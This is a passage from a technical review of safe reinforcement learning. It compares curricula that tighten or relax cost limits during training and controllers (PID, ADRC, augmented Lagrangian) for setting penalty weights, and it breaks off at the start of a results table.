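Yang's algorithm has a list of thresholds, and the lowest is the final limit. Before each update of λ, it picks the highest threshold at or below the agent's current cost as the limit. With thresholds of 25, 50, 75 and 100, an agent with a cost of 80 gets a limit of 75, and an agent with a cost of 60 gets a limit of 50.

Since the chosen limit is never above the cost, λ cannot fall until the cost drops below the lowest threshold. But the limit can loosen again, which CLiC does not allow. If the agent's cost goes back up from 60 to 80, its limit rises from 50 to 75, and λ then rises by 5β per update instead of 10β. The agent can therefore face less pressure to reduce its cost after that cost has risen.

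Yang compared this method with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym, using the Point robot and five seeds per task. On most tasks, the self-paced version ended with a higher return and a similar cost. Its return rose much faster early on, but its cost fell more slowly, so the robot broke the strict limit more during training. The method brought no significant gain on Push2, the harder box-pushing task. Yang suspects that this task is difficult even without a cost limit. If that is right, loosening the limit could not help much. In a toy optimisation problem in the thesis, the self-paced method escapes a poor solution where the ordinary method gets stuck.

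The thesis also includes simulated driving tests, in which a car that can skid must follow a circle or a random path at a set speed. The cost is how far the car strays beyond the edge of the lane. On the circle, the self-paced method had slightly higher returns and trained more steadily. Its advantage in return grew with the target speed and was larger on the random paths.

At 5 metres per second, the fastest setting plotted, the self-paced method did not reach a safe policy on either course. Yang's explanation is that the car had already learned to drive aggressively and would have needed much longer to unlearn this. As in the second river layout, the agent had learned behaviour under the loose limit that the strict limit rules out. A curriculum that tightens the limit therefore needs enough training under the strict limit to correct such behaviour, and a final check that the policy is safe.

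### Giving CPO extra room early on

In CPO, the limit directly affects every policy update. If no policy change of the permitted size can meet the limit, CPO takes a step that reduces cost without regard to return. An untrained policy under a strict limit may need many such steps, and it learns nothing about its task from them. A looser limit makes these steps less common.

*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) loosens the constraint more selectively. Its method, ESB-CPO, leaves d unchanged and adds an extra budget to CPO's estimate. The extra budget comes from states where the episode's cost has already exceeded the limit. It is positive, giving the agent more room, when a policy update makes dangerous moves from those states less likely, and negative when the update makes them more likely.

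The extra budget is proportional to α/(1 − α), where α starts just below 1 and falls towards 0. The factor is 9 at α = 0.9, 1 at α = 0.5 and about 0.1 at α = 0.1, so most of the extra budget disappears early in α's decline. The algorithm adjusts α automatically, based on how the constraint is affecting the policy.

Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with CPO, two other constrained methods and unconstrained TRPO on four simulated tasks. ESB-CPO's return was higher than that of most of the other methods and was either the best or close to it, but its cost was high early in training. On a task where a drone has to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region, ESB-CPO began with returns and costs close to TRPO's, and its cost then fell gradually to the limit. On all four tasks, its final cost met the limit or came very close.

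On one task, with Safety Gym's four-legged robot, the limit was close to the cost that TRPO incurred without a constraint. Some of the constrained baselines still earned much less return than TRPO, while ESB-CPO eventually matched it. Constrained algorithms can apparently lose return even when the limit rules out very little.

ESB-CPO also replaces CPO's usual estimate of how an action affects cost, so the gain could have come from that change. An ablation on two tasks removed only the extra budget that shrinks over time. Without it, the return was significantly lower and the cost slightly lower. The extra budget therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although a little of that return may have come from allowing the agent a slightly higher cost.

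### A short loose phase can be enough

CLiC keeps the limit loose for most of training, whereas *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) used a looser limit for only the first 15%. In its robot experiments, the limit fell linearly from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps.

Their algorithm, SMPO, multiplies the task reward by a factor that depends on C, the episode's cost so far plus the critic's prediction of what is still to come. For a limit of 25, the factor is almost exactly

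$$f=1-3^{\,C-d}$$

It is close to 1 while C is well below the limit, then falls to 0.67 at C = 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. An untrained critic that overestimates cost by a few points can turn a reward for good driving into a large penalty. Zhang and Guo introduced the loose phase partly to protect the agent from such errors.

They also ran SMPO with the limit fixed at 25 from the start. On the easier goal task for the Point robot, the fixed limit lowered the reward early in training, but the gap did not last. On the harder goal task, the fixed limit made the reward much lower and more variable between runs. The fixed limit mainly affected reward, so the loose phase apparently did not leave the agents less safe. Each version had only three runs, but the test is unusually clean because only the schedule differs.

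### From no limit to zero collisions

In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) lower the allowed violation from infinity to zero. They test this with three simulated agents that must move to three landmarks without coming too close to one another.

| Stage | Training steps | Required distance between agents | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | None | None |
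| 2 | 20 million | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 20 million | 0.3 | 12.5 |

Only the required distance tightens in stages. The penalty goes from zero to its full weight all at once, after 30 million training steps. The agents kept their reward for reaching the landmarks, and by the end they had fewer collisions and fewer failed attempts than agents trained with an established reward design. As with Freitag and colleagues' robots, an abrupt penalty did not permanently destroy the skill while the task reward remained.

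The result is weak evidence about the curriculum itself, because the agents in the comparison had different rewards and their episodes did not end at a collision. Ni and colleagues used three seeds and did not test their own design with the full distance and penalty from the first step.

The first stage also helps to set the penalty. Ni and colleagues prove that, in a system without noise, a penalty above a certain value makes the best policy avoid collisions. That value depends on how fast the agents could finish if collisions did not matter, which the first stage measures. In their tests of the later stages, a penalty ten times larger prevented collisions but left more landmarks uncovered, while one ten times smaller allowed more collisions. However, the method leaves the agents free to collide for 43% of training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

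### What if the limit tightens too fast?

The nearest thing to a test of abrupt tightening is a language-model study of answer length rather than safety. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) trained two small models to solve school maths problems within a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes. The limit was between 10% and 35% of the length of the original model's answer. Correct answers within the limit earned a reward of 1, and all other answers earned nothing.

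Giving no reward to answers over a length limit is stricter than limiting average cost, because a model whose answers are all too long never earns any reward. CurlTraC, a method from Tzannetos and colleagues, therefore sets a limit for each problem based on the model's recent attempts. It picks the tightest limit at which about half of those attempts would still earn a reward, and never goes below the final limit.

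They also prove that this can greatly reduce training in a simple case. An agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of H levels, and only the leftmost path meets the limit. Random choices find that path once in 2ᴴ attempts on average. With the curriculum, half of the first attempts earn a reward, and the agent learns one level at a time, so the number of attempts it needs grows no faster than H³. If we allow a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 2,750 attempts for 12 levels, against 4,096 without the curriculum. For 20 levels, it gives about 12,400 against more than a million. In this tree, however, each looser limit leads the agent towards the leftmost path, unlike in the second river layout.

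On the maths problems, Tzannetos and colleagues compared CurlTraC with applying the full limit from the start and with two preset exponential schedules like CLiC's. Training lasted 250,000 to a million episodes. One schedule reached the final limit halfway through and the other after 50,000 episodes. The table gives the share of test problems from the SVAMP and GSM8K sets that each model solved within the limit, averaged over three runs.

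| | SVAMP, Qwen | GSM8K, Qwen | SVAMP, MetaMath | GSM8K, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full limit from the start | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preset, over 50,000 episodes | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preset, over half of training | 55% | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| CurlTraC | 74% | 60% | 63% | 53% |

The fast schedule did no better than applying the full limit from the start in any column. The limit probably reached its final value before the models had learned to write short answers, and from then on they received no reward. The slower preset schedule helped in three cases out of four, but it still tightened the limit too fast for some problems. On SVAMP, the Qwen model trained with CurlTraC cut its average answer from about 140 tokens to three. But the strict limit still lowered its overall accuracy to about 74%, against about 91% for the same model trained without a limit.

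These results suggest that a sudden cut in the limit is dangerous when an agent over the limit earns no reward. They apply less well to robots that still earn task reward when over the limit, where the effect probably depends on how the algorithm uses the limit. PPO-Lagrangian would turn the cut into a gradual rise in λ. CPO might respond with a long run of policy updates that only reduce cost, which would leave the robot with no incentive to do its task, much like the robots in PACT.

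A sudden drop in the limit would affect SMPO the most. If a robot had already reached a cost of 40 in an episode when the limit dropped from 50 to 25, the formula would multiply the robot's reward by about −14 million. Zhang and Guo's schedule lowers the limit by 0.5 per epoch, so the multiplier for a robot at that cost would be about −0.7 when the limit first fell below 40.

No one has tested these predictions by comparing abrupt and gradual tightening of the limit on the same robot. CRAX includes an abrupt switch from unconstrained to constrained training, but no gradual tightening of d to compare it with.

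## When is it better to start strict and relax?

Starting strict is better when violations during training can do real damage, such as when a physical robot falls or collides with something. Over 10,000 episodes, the linear schedule that lowers the cost limit from 100 to 25 allows about 375,000 more unsafe steps than a fixed limit of 25 would.

An agent learns to respect a strict limit largely by breaking it, so the limit alone does not prevent violations. Daneshmand and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with a limit of one fall in twenty episodes. With CPO, it ended up falling in nearly every episode. It fell 37,364 times during training, compared with 17,458 times for plain PPO, which had no limit. Most methods that start strict therefore add a safeguard to protect the agent early in training, and withdraw it as the agent improves.

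### A safe region that grows

In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues' method, the learner controls the robot while its height and tilt are within a distance ρ of upright, and the recovery controller takes over beyond that. This radius grows with each policy update u, out of N in total:

$$\rho_u=\rho_0+\frac{u-1}{N}\,\rho_{\max}$$

The rescues complicate learning because PPO assumes that the learner chose every action in its data. SafeExplorer therefore updates the policy only on actions the learner chose, although the outcome of a rescue still counts towards the return for those actions. The learner also imitates the controller's actions, but only from successful rescues.

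Daneshmand and colleagues compared this with plain PPO on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. The last column also counts the falls that occurred while training the recovery controller:

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
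| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The larger reductions apply if the controller can learn in a simulator, where falls do no damage. If it has to learn on the real robot, most of the benefit disappears on Ant and Go1.

SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots, so the strict start did not hurt task performance. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, SafeExplorer's final reward was 2,698, compared with 259 for PPO.

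The method needs a reliable recovery controller. The one for Ant completed 70% to 91% of its rescues, while the other two completed at least 97%. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, poor controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO, so Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a controller's success rate before using it. In some tasks, a good controller may be as hard to build as the policy. For example, the robot hand that turns a pen would need a controller that steadies the pen before it slips.

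### Loosening gradually or in jumps

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested four ways of setting the radius on Ant, again with ten seeds each. These runs used a larger maximum radius than the main experiment, so the numbers differ slightly from those above.

| How the safe region grew | Final reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 2,938 | 1,058 |
| Logarithmically | 3,055 | 1,120 |
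| In four jumps | 1,601 | 5,796 |
| Full size from the start | 305 | 30,305 |

The two smooth schedules did about equally well. Under the schedule with four jumps, the robot fell more than five times as often and earned roughly half the reward.

This test directly compares gradual and abrupt change, but it changes the robot's protection, not the task reward or a penalty weight. When the region suddenly expands, the learner has to control the robot in poses it has never handled. The controller also takes over later, when the robot is further from upright and presumably harder to save. By contrast, a sudden rise in λ changes which actions are worth taking but does not itself put the robot in unfamiliar states. The test therefore cannot show whether a designer should raise a penalty gradually or all at once. That choice made little difference in Freitag and colleagues' experiments.

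Gradual loosening wasn't enough on its own, either. In another test on Ant, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the linear schedule but removed the imitation of successful rescues. Reward dropped from 2,698 to 460, and falls rose from 866 to 30,321.

They also tried keeping the region at a constant size. At a quarter of the maximum radius, Ant fell only four times in all of training, but its reward stayed at 990, with almost no variation between runs. The standard Ant reward includes 1 point for every step the robot stays healthy, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the permanently strict limit had probably led the robot to stand still.

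On Go1, however, a constant region of half the maximum size worked about as well as a growing one. The constant region led to 390 falls and a reward of 5,409, compared with 830 falls and a reward of 5,509 for the growing region. Even when a schedule doesn't beat the best constant size, it can save the designer from having to search for that size.

### A teacher that steps in

An earlier method adapts the protection to each learner's progress. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with a parent ready to catch them, and later with only knee and elbow guards. Their system, CISR, has an automatic teacher with a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner to safety when it enters one.

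If the trigger states completely surround the unsafe states, the student cannot reach an unsafe state without a rescue. To stop it from relying on rescues, the teacher also limits how many it may use. Suppose the final task allows an average of κ failures per episode, while the teacher allows κ′ failures and τ rescues. A policy that meets the teacher's limits is also safe without the teacher if

$$\kappa'+\tau\le\kappa$$

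because, at worst, every rescue would have been a failure.

CISR learns the order of interventions by training a series of students:

1. A new student trains under the first intervention in the current plan.
2. The teacher periodically measures the student's average return and how far it exceeds its allowance of rescues.
3. When the return is high enough and the excess low enough, the student moves on to the next intervention.
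4. At the end, the teacher scores the student's final policy and uses the result to choose a better plan for the next student.

A plan with one switch has only four settings: the two interventions and the two thresholds for moving between them. An optimisation method can therefore find a good plan with few students. On the Frozen Lake gridworld, this took 30 students.

Turchetta and colleagues also tested CISR on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad without sensing its distance from the ground. The narrow intervention keeps the craft within a small part of the space, and the wide one gives it more freedom. Each row is an average over ten students:

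| Intervention | Successful landings after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow throughout | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide throughout | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 1.6 |

Starting strict and then relaxing nearly matched the success rate of unprotected training, with hardly any failures. The same plan worked for student agents with noisy sensors, which landed successfully 86.7% of the time after about three training failures. This suggests that a designer could find the plan in a simulator and then use it on a physical machine.

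On Frozen Lake, CISR's best plan used a different kind of order, with soft resets first and hard resets later. A soft reset moves the student back one step when it gets too close to a hole, and a hard reset sends it back to the start. Students who trained only with hard resets never reached the goal. Soft resets let students reach it, but their progress then stalled because mistakes had so little consequence.

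The consequences of mistakes therefore became more severe over time, much as they do under a penalty ramp, while the student stayed protected from the holes throughout. A designer can schedule the protection and the consequences separately, keeping the protection complete while the student is a novice and making the consequences of needing it mild at first and more severe later.

In *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, Sextro and Loos reimplemented CISR and found that a simpler teacher, which always moved the student back six steps, did better. Its students succeeded 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the learned plan and 64.1% with no teacher. Every teacher prevented all training failures, while students without one failed about 3,700 times. The trigger states provided this safety regardless of the schedule. The comparison favours the simple rule somewhat, because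 Sextro and Loos chose six steps after trying one to nine on the same map.

CISR can't be used when nobody can define the trigger states or move the agent to safety. Trigger states are much harder to define for a car that sees the road through a camera than on a grid, where the teacher can count squares to the nearest hole. Sextro and Loos point out that trigger states can also cover so much of a map that the student cannot reach the goal.

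### Starting with safer tasks

If nobody can rescue the agent, a designer may still be able to choose which tasks it trains on. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) keep the cost limit at zero throughout training and change the task. In their navigation problems, a task consists of a goal position and a tolerance, which is how close the agent has to get to the goal.

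Safe curriculum generation (SCG) first favours tasks in which the agent has incurred little cost. Once the median cost of its stored tasks is low enough, it favours tasks with high reward. When the median reward is also high enough, SCG moves towards the target tasks, choosing only those where the agent's predicted cost and reward meet both thresholds.

A curriculum that considers only reward can lead the agent into danger. In one maze, the shortest route to the target area crosses hazards. An existing method called CURROT placed its practice goals along this route because goals there were close to the start and easy to reach. SCG placed most of its goals along a longer, safe corridor.

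Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG on the maze and two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using PPO-Lagrangian to train the agent. SCG ended with zero cost and the highest median success rate in all three. Some other methods had similar or lower excess cost during training, but they did not reliably learn the task. In the maze, for instance, training directly on the target tasks led to very little excess cost but inconsistent success, which could be another case of inaction.

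The case for putting low cost strictly before high reward is weaker. When Koprulu and colleagues removed the low-cost phase on the box-pushing task, excess cost rose only slightly. Several runs ended with unsafe policies, but each version had only five runs. Removing both preparatory phases led to the highest excess cost and a lower success rate.

A designer can also arrange the tasks by hand. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, built six easier versions of a navigation task, each slightly closer to the target version with its full set of hazards. The cost limit was 5 in all of them. In their adaptive curriculum, the agent moves on after enough training epochs in which it completes the task and its expected cost is at most β times the limit. With β = 0.8, it needs an expected cost of 4 or less, while a β above 1 lets it advance before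 it meets the limit. They report less excess cost during training, with minimal loss in task performance.

All of this requires control over the environment and some tasks that are safe for a novice. A learner driver can begin in an empty car park, but a robot that has to learn in a busy warehouse may have no similarly safe place to start. SCG can search for safer tasks if its initial ones are dangerous, but the search may take several rounds, and the agent incurs safety costs in the meantime.

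### Raising the cost limit

CLiC and the method of Tzannetos and colleagues tighten a limit during training. Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), instead starts with a cost limit below the target and raises it. In Safety Gym, for example, the limit went from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

Sootla and colleagues started with a strict limit and relaxed it because they noticed that lower limits led to smaller spikes in cost early in training. This is likely in part because a Lagrange multiplier rises faster when the agent's cost is further above the limit.

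Simmer also includes the remaining budget, z, in the agent's input. It starts at the current limit and falls as the agent incurs costs:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With no discounting, an agent that starts with a budget of 25 and spends 10 steps in hazards has 15 left. Two agents in the same place may need to act differently if one has already used up its budget, and without z they cannot tell which situation they are in.

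The limit does not have to rise on a fixed timetable. One version of Simmer compares the measured cost C with a planned limit and adjusts the actual limit by

$$\Delta d=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_i e_i,\qquad e_k=d_k^{\text{plan}}-C_k$$

up to a maximum change per step. K_p sets how strongly the limit reacts to the current gap, and K_i how strongly it reacts to the sum of recent gaps. If the agent is costlier than planned, the limit falls again.

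On a pendulum swing-up task, adding Simmer's schedule reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, though an initial burst of violations remained. The agents with and without the schedule could both see their remaining budget, so the schedule probably explains the improvement. In Safety Gym, a Lagrangian method with Simmer had similar returns to the same method without it, and generally lower costs both during and after training. This comparison is less clear because only the agent with Simmer could see its remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues note that Simmer needs more training experience, since the agent effectively learns a series of policies.

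CLiC improved task performance but incurred extra cost during training, whereas Simmer reduced the cost at about the same performance. The studies used different algorithms and difficulty levels, so they don't show whether starting strict or starting lenient leads to the better final policy.

Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task under every limit in the schedule. This assumption fails in the river layout where the shortest crossing covers five squares. With a limit below five, the best safe policy is to stay on the bank, so the agent would learn nothing about crossing until the limit reached five. It would then face the final limit without any practice at crossing, which is the situation CLiC was designed to avoid.

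### Relaxing as the evidence comes in

A designer can also allow more freedom without planning a schedule. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good at the task. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment and uses it to decide when the new policy may act.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the estimate is 16. The total of 26 exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy acts instead. With more training, the model may become less uncertain and the estimate fall to 13. The total is then 23, so the new policy is allowed to take the same action under the same limit.

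The new policy trains on simulated experience from the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without causing harm. Each simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned. This gives the new policy an incentive to keep control whenever it can do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets the cost limit in every training episode and eventually approaches the best safe policy. The proof requires a cautious policy that is actually safe, a model whose uncertainty estimates are not too low, and known bounds on how sharply the environment can change. In their experiments, some of them on real hardware, SOOPER was safer and performed better than the methods they compared it with. It cannot help when no safe policy is available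 at the start.

### Do violations during training matter?

The choice of direction depends on whether a violation during training matters in itself. Let h be the harm from one violation, ΔN the number of extra violations that a loose start causes, and G the value of the better final policy it produces, measured in the same units as h. The loose start is worthwhile if

$$G>h\,\Delta N$$

In a simulator, h is zero, so any improvement in the final policy justifies a loose start. On a physical robot, h might be the price of a replacement leg, and ΔN can reach the thousands.

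The answer can change between stages of the same project. A robot can learn its task in a simulator with a loose limit or none, then continue training on hardware under strict protection that relaxes as the robot improves. SOOPER can use a policy trained in a simulator as its cautious starting point, and Daneshmand and colleagues suggest SafeExplorer for fine-tuning such policies as well as for training from scratch. If a single failure on hardware could injure someone, the robot should stay in the simulator until the hardware stage has a recovery controller, safe starting tasks or a cautious policy.

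## Can the learner set the penalty itself without oscillating?

An algorithm can set its own penalty weight with little oscillation, but the designer then has to tune the rule that sets it. PPO-Lagrangian and most of its relatives apply the same basic rule after each epoch (a batch of training episodes), with β setting the size of the update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

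### A ramp that nobody planned

The multiplier λ usually starts at or near zero and rises gradually while the cost exceeds the limit, with no preset target. For example, if β is 0.05, the limit is 25 and the robot's cost stays at 75, λ rises by 2.5 per epoch and goes from zero to 25 in ten epochs.

Because violations alone drive this ramp, the penalty can reach full strength before the agent has learned the task. The novice in the break-even example earns 1 for a success and has an expected cost of 2 per attempt. With a limit of 0.5 and the same β, λ rises by 0.075 in the first epoch, already three times the weight at which idling beats trying. If the cost stays at 2, λ reaches 0.45 after six epochs. At that weight, the half-trained agent from the same example, which succeeds half the time at an expected cost of 1.1, only just breaks even.

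The penalty's timing is better when the agent can break the safety limit only after it has gained some skill. HalfCheetah could not exceed its speed cap until it had learned to run, so a multiplier that started at zero would stay there until then, and the penalty would start late without a separate trigger.

The rule also lets an idle agent start trying again. An agent that has stopped trying has a cost of 0, so λ falls by βd per epoch. For the novice, that is 0.025 per epoch, so λ takes 17 epochs to fall from 0.45 to the point where trying is worthwhile again. If the limit is 0, however, λ can never fall. This may be why PPO-Lagrangian never recovered from its early inaction on Car-Racing.

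### Why the cost swings

A skilled agent has a different problem. Let y be the excess cost, J_C − d. At some value of λ, the reward's pull towards riskier behaviour and the penalty's pull away from it cancel out. If we measure λ from that balance point, a simple model of training is

$$y'=-a\lambda,\qquad \lambda'=by$$

where a is how strongly the policy responds to the penalty and b is how strongly the multiplier responds to the cost. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

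$$y''=-ab\,y$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction. The cost swings around the limit forever, and each swing takes 2π/√(ab) epochs. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, that is about 31 epochs. For a limit of 25, a starting cost of 45 and a balance point of 8, one full swing looks like this:

| Epoch | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 45 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Penalty weight λ | 8 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

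The penalty is largest at epoch 8, when the cost has just fallen to the limit, so the cost keeps falling. It is smallest at epoch 24, when the cost is rising again. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag when Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo, learned to press buttons.

Real training usually damps the swings somewhat. In the full equations, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can have this effect, so the swings may fade by themselves. But the simplified model also leaves out the fact that cost cannot go below zero, which makes the problem worse.

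The multiplier λ is a running sum of past excesses over the cost limit, scaled by β. With a limit of 25, a robot that spends ten epochs at a cost of 75 adds 500β to λ. An epoch with zero cost subtracts only 25β, so even a robot that never enters a hazard again needs 20 epochs to bring λ back to where it was, whatever the value of β. A short burst of violations can therefore lead to a long period of excessive caution, and a stricter limit makes that period longer.

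### Damping the swings

Control engineers call a rule based on a running sum *integral control*, and they have a standard remedy for its swings. It is to add a *proportional* term, K_P·y, which depends only on the current excess. The penalty then eases off as the cost approaches the limit, instead of peaking there. In the spring model, this adds friction:

$$y''+aK_P\,y'+ab\,y=0,\qquad \zeta=\frac{K_P}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

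The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the swings fade. When ζ is 0, they never fade, and when it is 1 or above, the cost settles without swinging. For the numbers above, ζ is 2K_P, so K_P = 0.5 removes the swings, while K_P = 0.1 makes each swing about 28% of the size of the previous one.

Stooke and colleagues brought this remedy to Lagrange multipliers in reinforcement learning, together with a *derivative* term that responds to a rising cost. The result is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

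$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,(J_{C,k}-d)+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\max(0,\,J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})\big)$$

I_k is the running sum of excesses, which never goes below zero, and K_I corresponds to β. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the basic rule.

The derivative term can act before the robot breaks the limit. Suppose the running sum is zero, the limit is 25 and the cost has just risen from 10 to 20. With K_P and K_D both at 0.1, the proportional term is −0.5 and the derivative term is 1, so λ is 0.5. The basic rule would have left λ at 0. Cost estimates are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms and measure the rise over 15 updates rather than one.

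With the basic rule, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most Safety Gym environments. Raising K_I made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered returns. At K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the robot had little chance to learn its task. Adding a proportional term allowed a much lower K_I. On Doggo's harder goal task, it reduced most of the swings to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1.

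They repeated this on three other tasks, with four runs per setting. For every K_I below 0.1, the proportional term reduced the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training.

In another test of the derivative term, the cost limit rose suddenly after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 for the Point robot and from 50 to 100 for Car. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually and overshot the new limit less. A controller can therefore soften an abrupt change in a schedule, at least when the limit loosens.

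### A controller with a schedule inside it

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything except the penalty that affects the cost as a single unknown disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent changes in cost and sets λ to cancel it.

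Written out, the rule is close to a PID controller with linked gains. The main difference is its target. Instead of aiming at d from the start, it aims at a moving limit that begins at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly. If the cost J₀ is steady at the start, this limit is

$$r(t)=d+(J_0-d)\,(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

where c_r sets the speed. With a starting cost of 75, a final limit of 25 and c_r = 0.1, the target is about 62 after ten time units, 45 after twenty and 30 after forty. This is a constraint curriculum, much like the preset schedules in CLiC.

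Zhang and colleagues tested three robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks each, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives their main results with PPO, as the share of training episodes over the limit and the average cost per episode:

| Task | Basic multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90%, cost 84 | 85%, cost 69 | 50%, cost 34 |
| Car, circle | 47%, cost 34 | 53%, cost 31 | 21%, cost 19 |
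| Racecar, goal | 81%, cost 54 | 72%, cost 49 | 47%, cost 30 |
| Racecar, pushing | 58%, cost 36 | 71%, cost 50 | 47%, cost 29 |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row, though its average cost was still above the limit in three of them. The advantage was less reliable with algorithms that learn from stored experience. When Racecar had to press buttons, the basic multiplier had fewer violations than ADRC with both DDPG (76% against 85%) and TD3 (72% against 84%).

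Violations can become rarer because the average cost is lower, even if the swings are no smaller. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, 39% of episodes went over the limit using PID with TRPO, compared with 1% using ADRC with TRPO. But ADRC's average cost was only 12 out of an allowed 25, and its average reward during training was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. With PPO, the average reward was 1,156 for ADRC and 1,366 for PID.

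An ablation shows how much of the gain comes from the moving limit. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a constant limit of 25 and left the rest of the controller unchanged. (The paper's main text swaps the labels of two ablations, so these numbers follow its appendix.)

| Share of episodes over the limit | Constant limit | Gradually tightened limit |
|---|---|---|
| Racecar, goal, PPO | 54% | 33% |
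| Racecar, goal, TRPO | 32% | 29% |
| Car, buttons, PPO | 93% | 94% |
| Car, buttons, TRPO | 75% | 26% |

Gradual tightening helped a lot in two cases and made almost no difference in the other two. Even the large gains are uncertain. The first row gives a violation rate of 33% with the full controller, but the main experiment found 47%, with a standard deviation of 22 points between seeds. Still, the ablation is direct evidence that a planned schedule can improve an adaptive multiplier.

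### Correcting harder while the limit is broken

A designer can get the effect of a proportional term without PID by penalising the square of the excess over the limit. The gradient of the squared excess is proportional to the excess, so the penalty is strong far above the limit and fades near it. Methods that combine a multiplier with a squared penalty are called *augmented Lagrangian methods*.

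*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses this idea for a harder problem. Its method, ALaM, limits the expected future cost from each state, rather than the average over episodes. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network provides. The weight that acts on the policy in state s is

$$\max\big(0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho\,F(s)\big)$$

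where F(s) is the predicted excess in that state and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty.

Using a network to set the multipliers makes oscillation worse, because an update for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states. The network can also lose the high multipliers it learned for a hazard once the policy stops going there. ALaM therefore uses the formula above to calculate a target for each multiplier, then trains the network to predict those targets. In an ablation, the usual method of adjusting the network's weights directly according to the violation led to larger swings.

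ALaM also raises ρ gradually and never lowers it. Every 200 policy updates, it raises ρ by 1% if violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5. A fivefold increase therefore takes at least 32,400 updates.

The tests used SAC as the base algorithm on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The basic multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, but the paper reports this as learning curves and averages rescaled for each task, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper's convergence proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy and predicted cost a convex one, which neural network policies do not generally satisfy.

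Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, apply an extra correction only while the agent is over the limit. Its strength depends on how sensitive the cost is to a change in the policy:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,y)}{\|\nabla y\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The gradient ∇y measures how quickly the excess cost changes as the network's weights change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the excess is 10 and α is 0.3. If the gradient has a length of 2, the formula adds 0.75 to the multiplier. If it has a length of 10, a small step changes the cost a lot, and the formula adds only 0.03. Adding less when the cost is sensitive to the weights avoids overshooting, and adding more when it is less sensitive speeds up recovery. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original constrained problem.

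They compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. All three methods in this table build on PPO:

| Task | Basic multiplier | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
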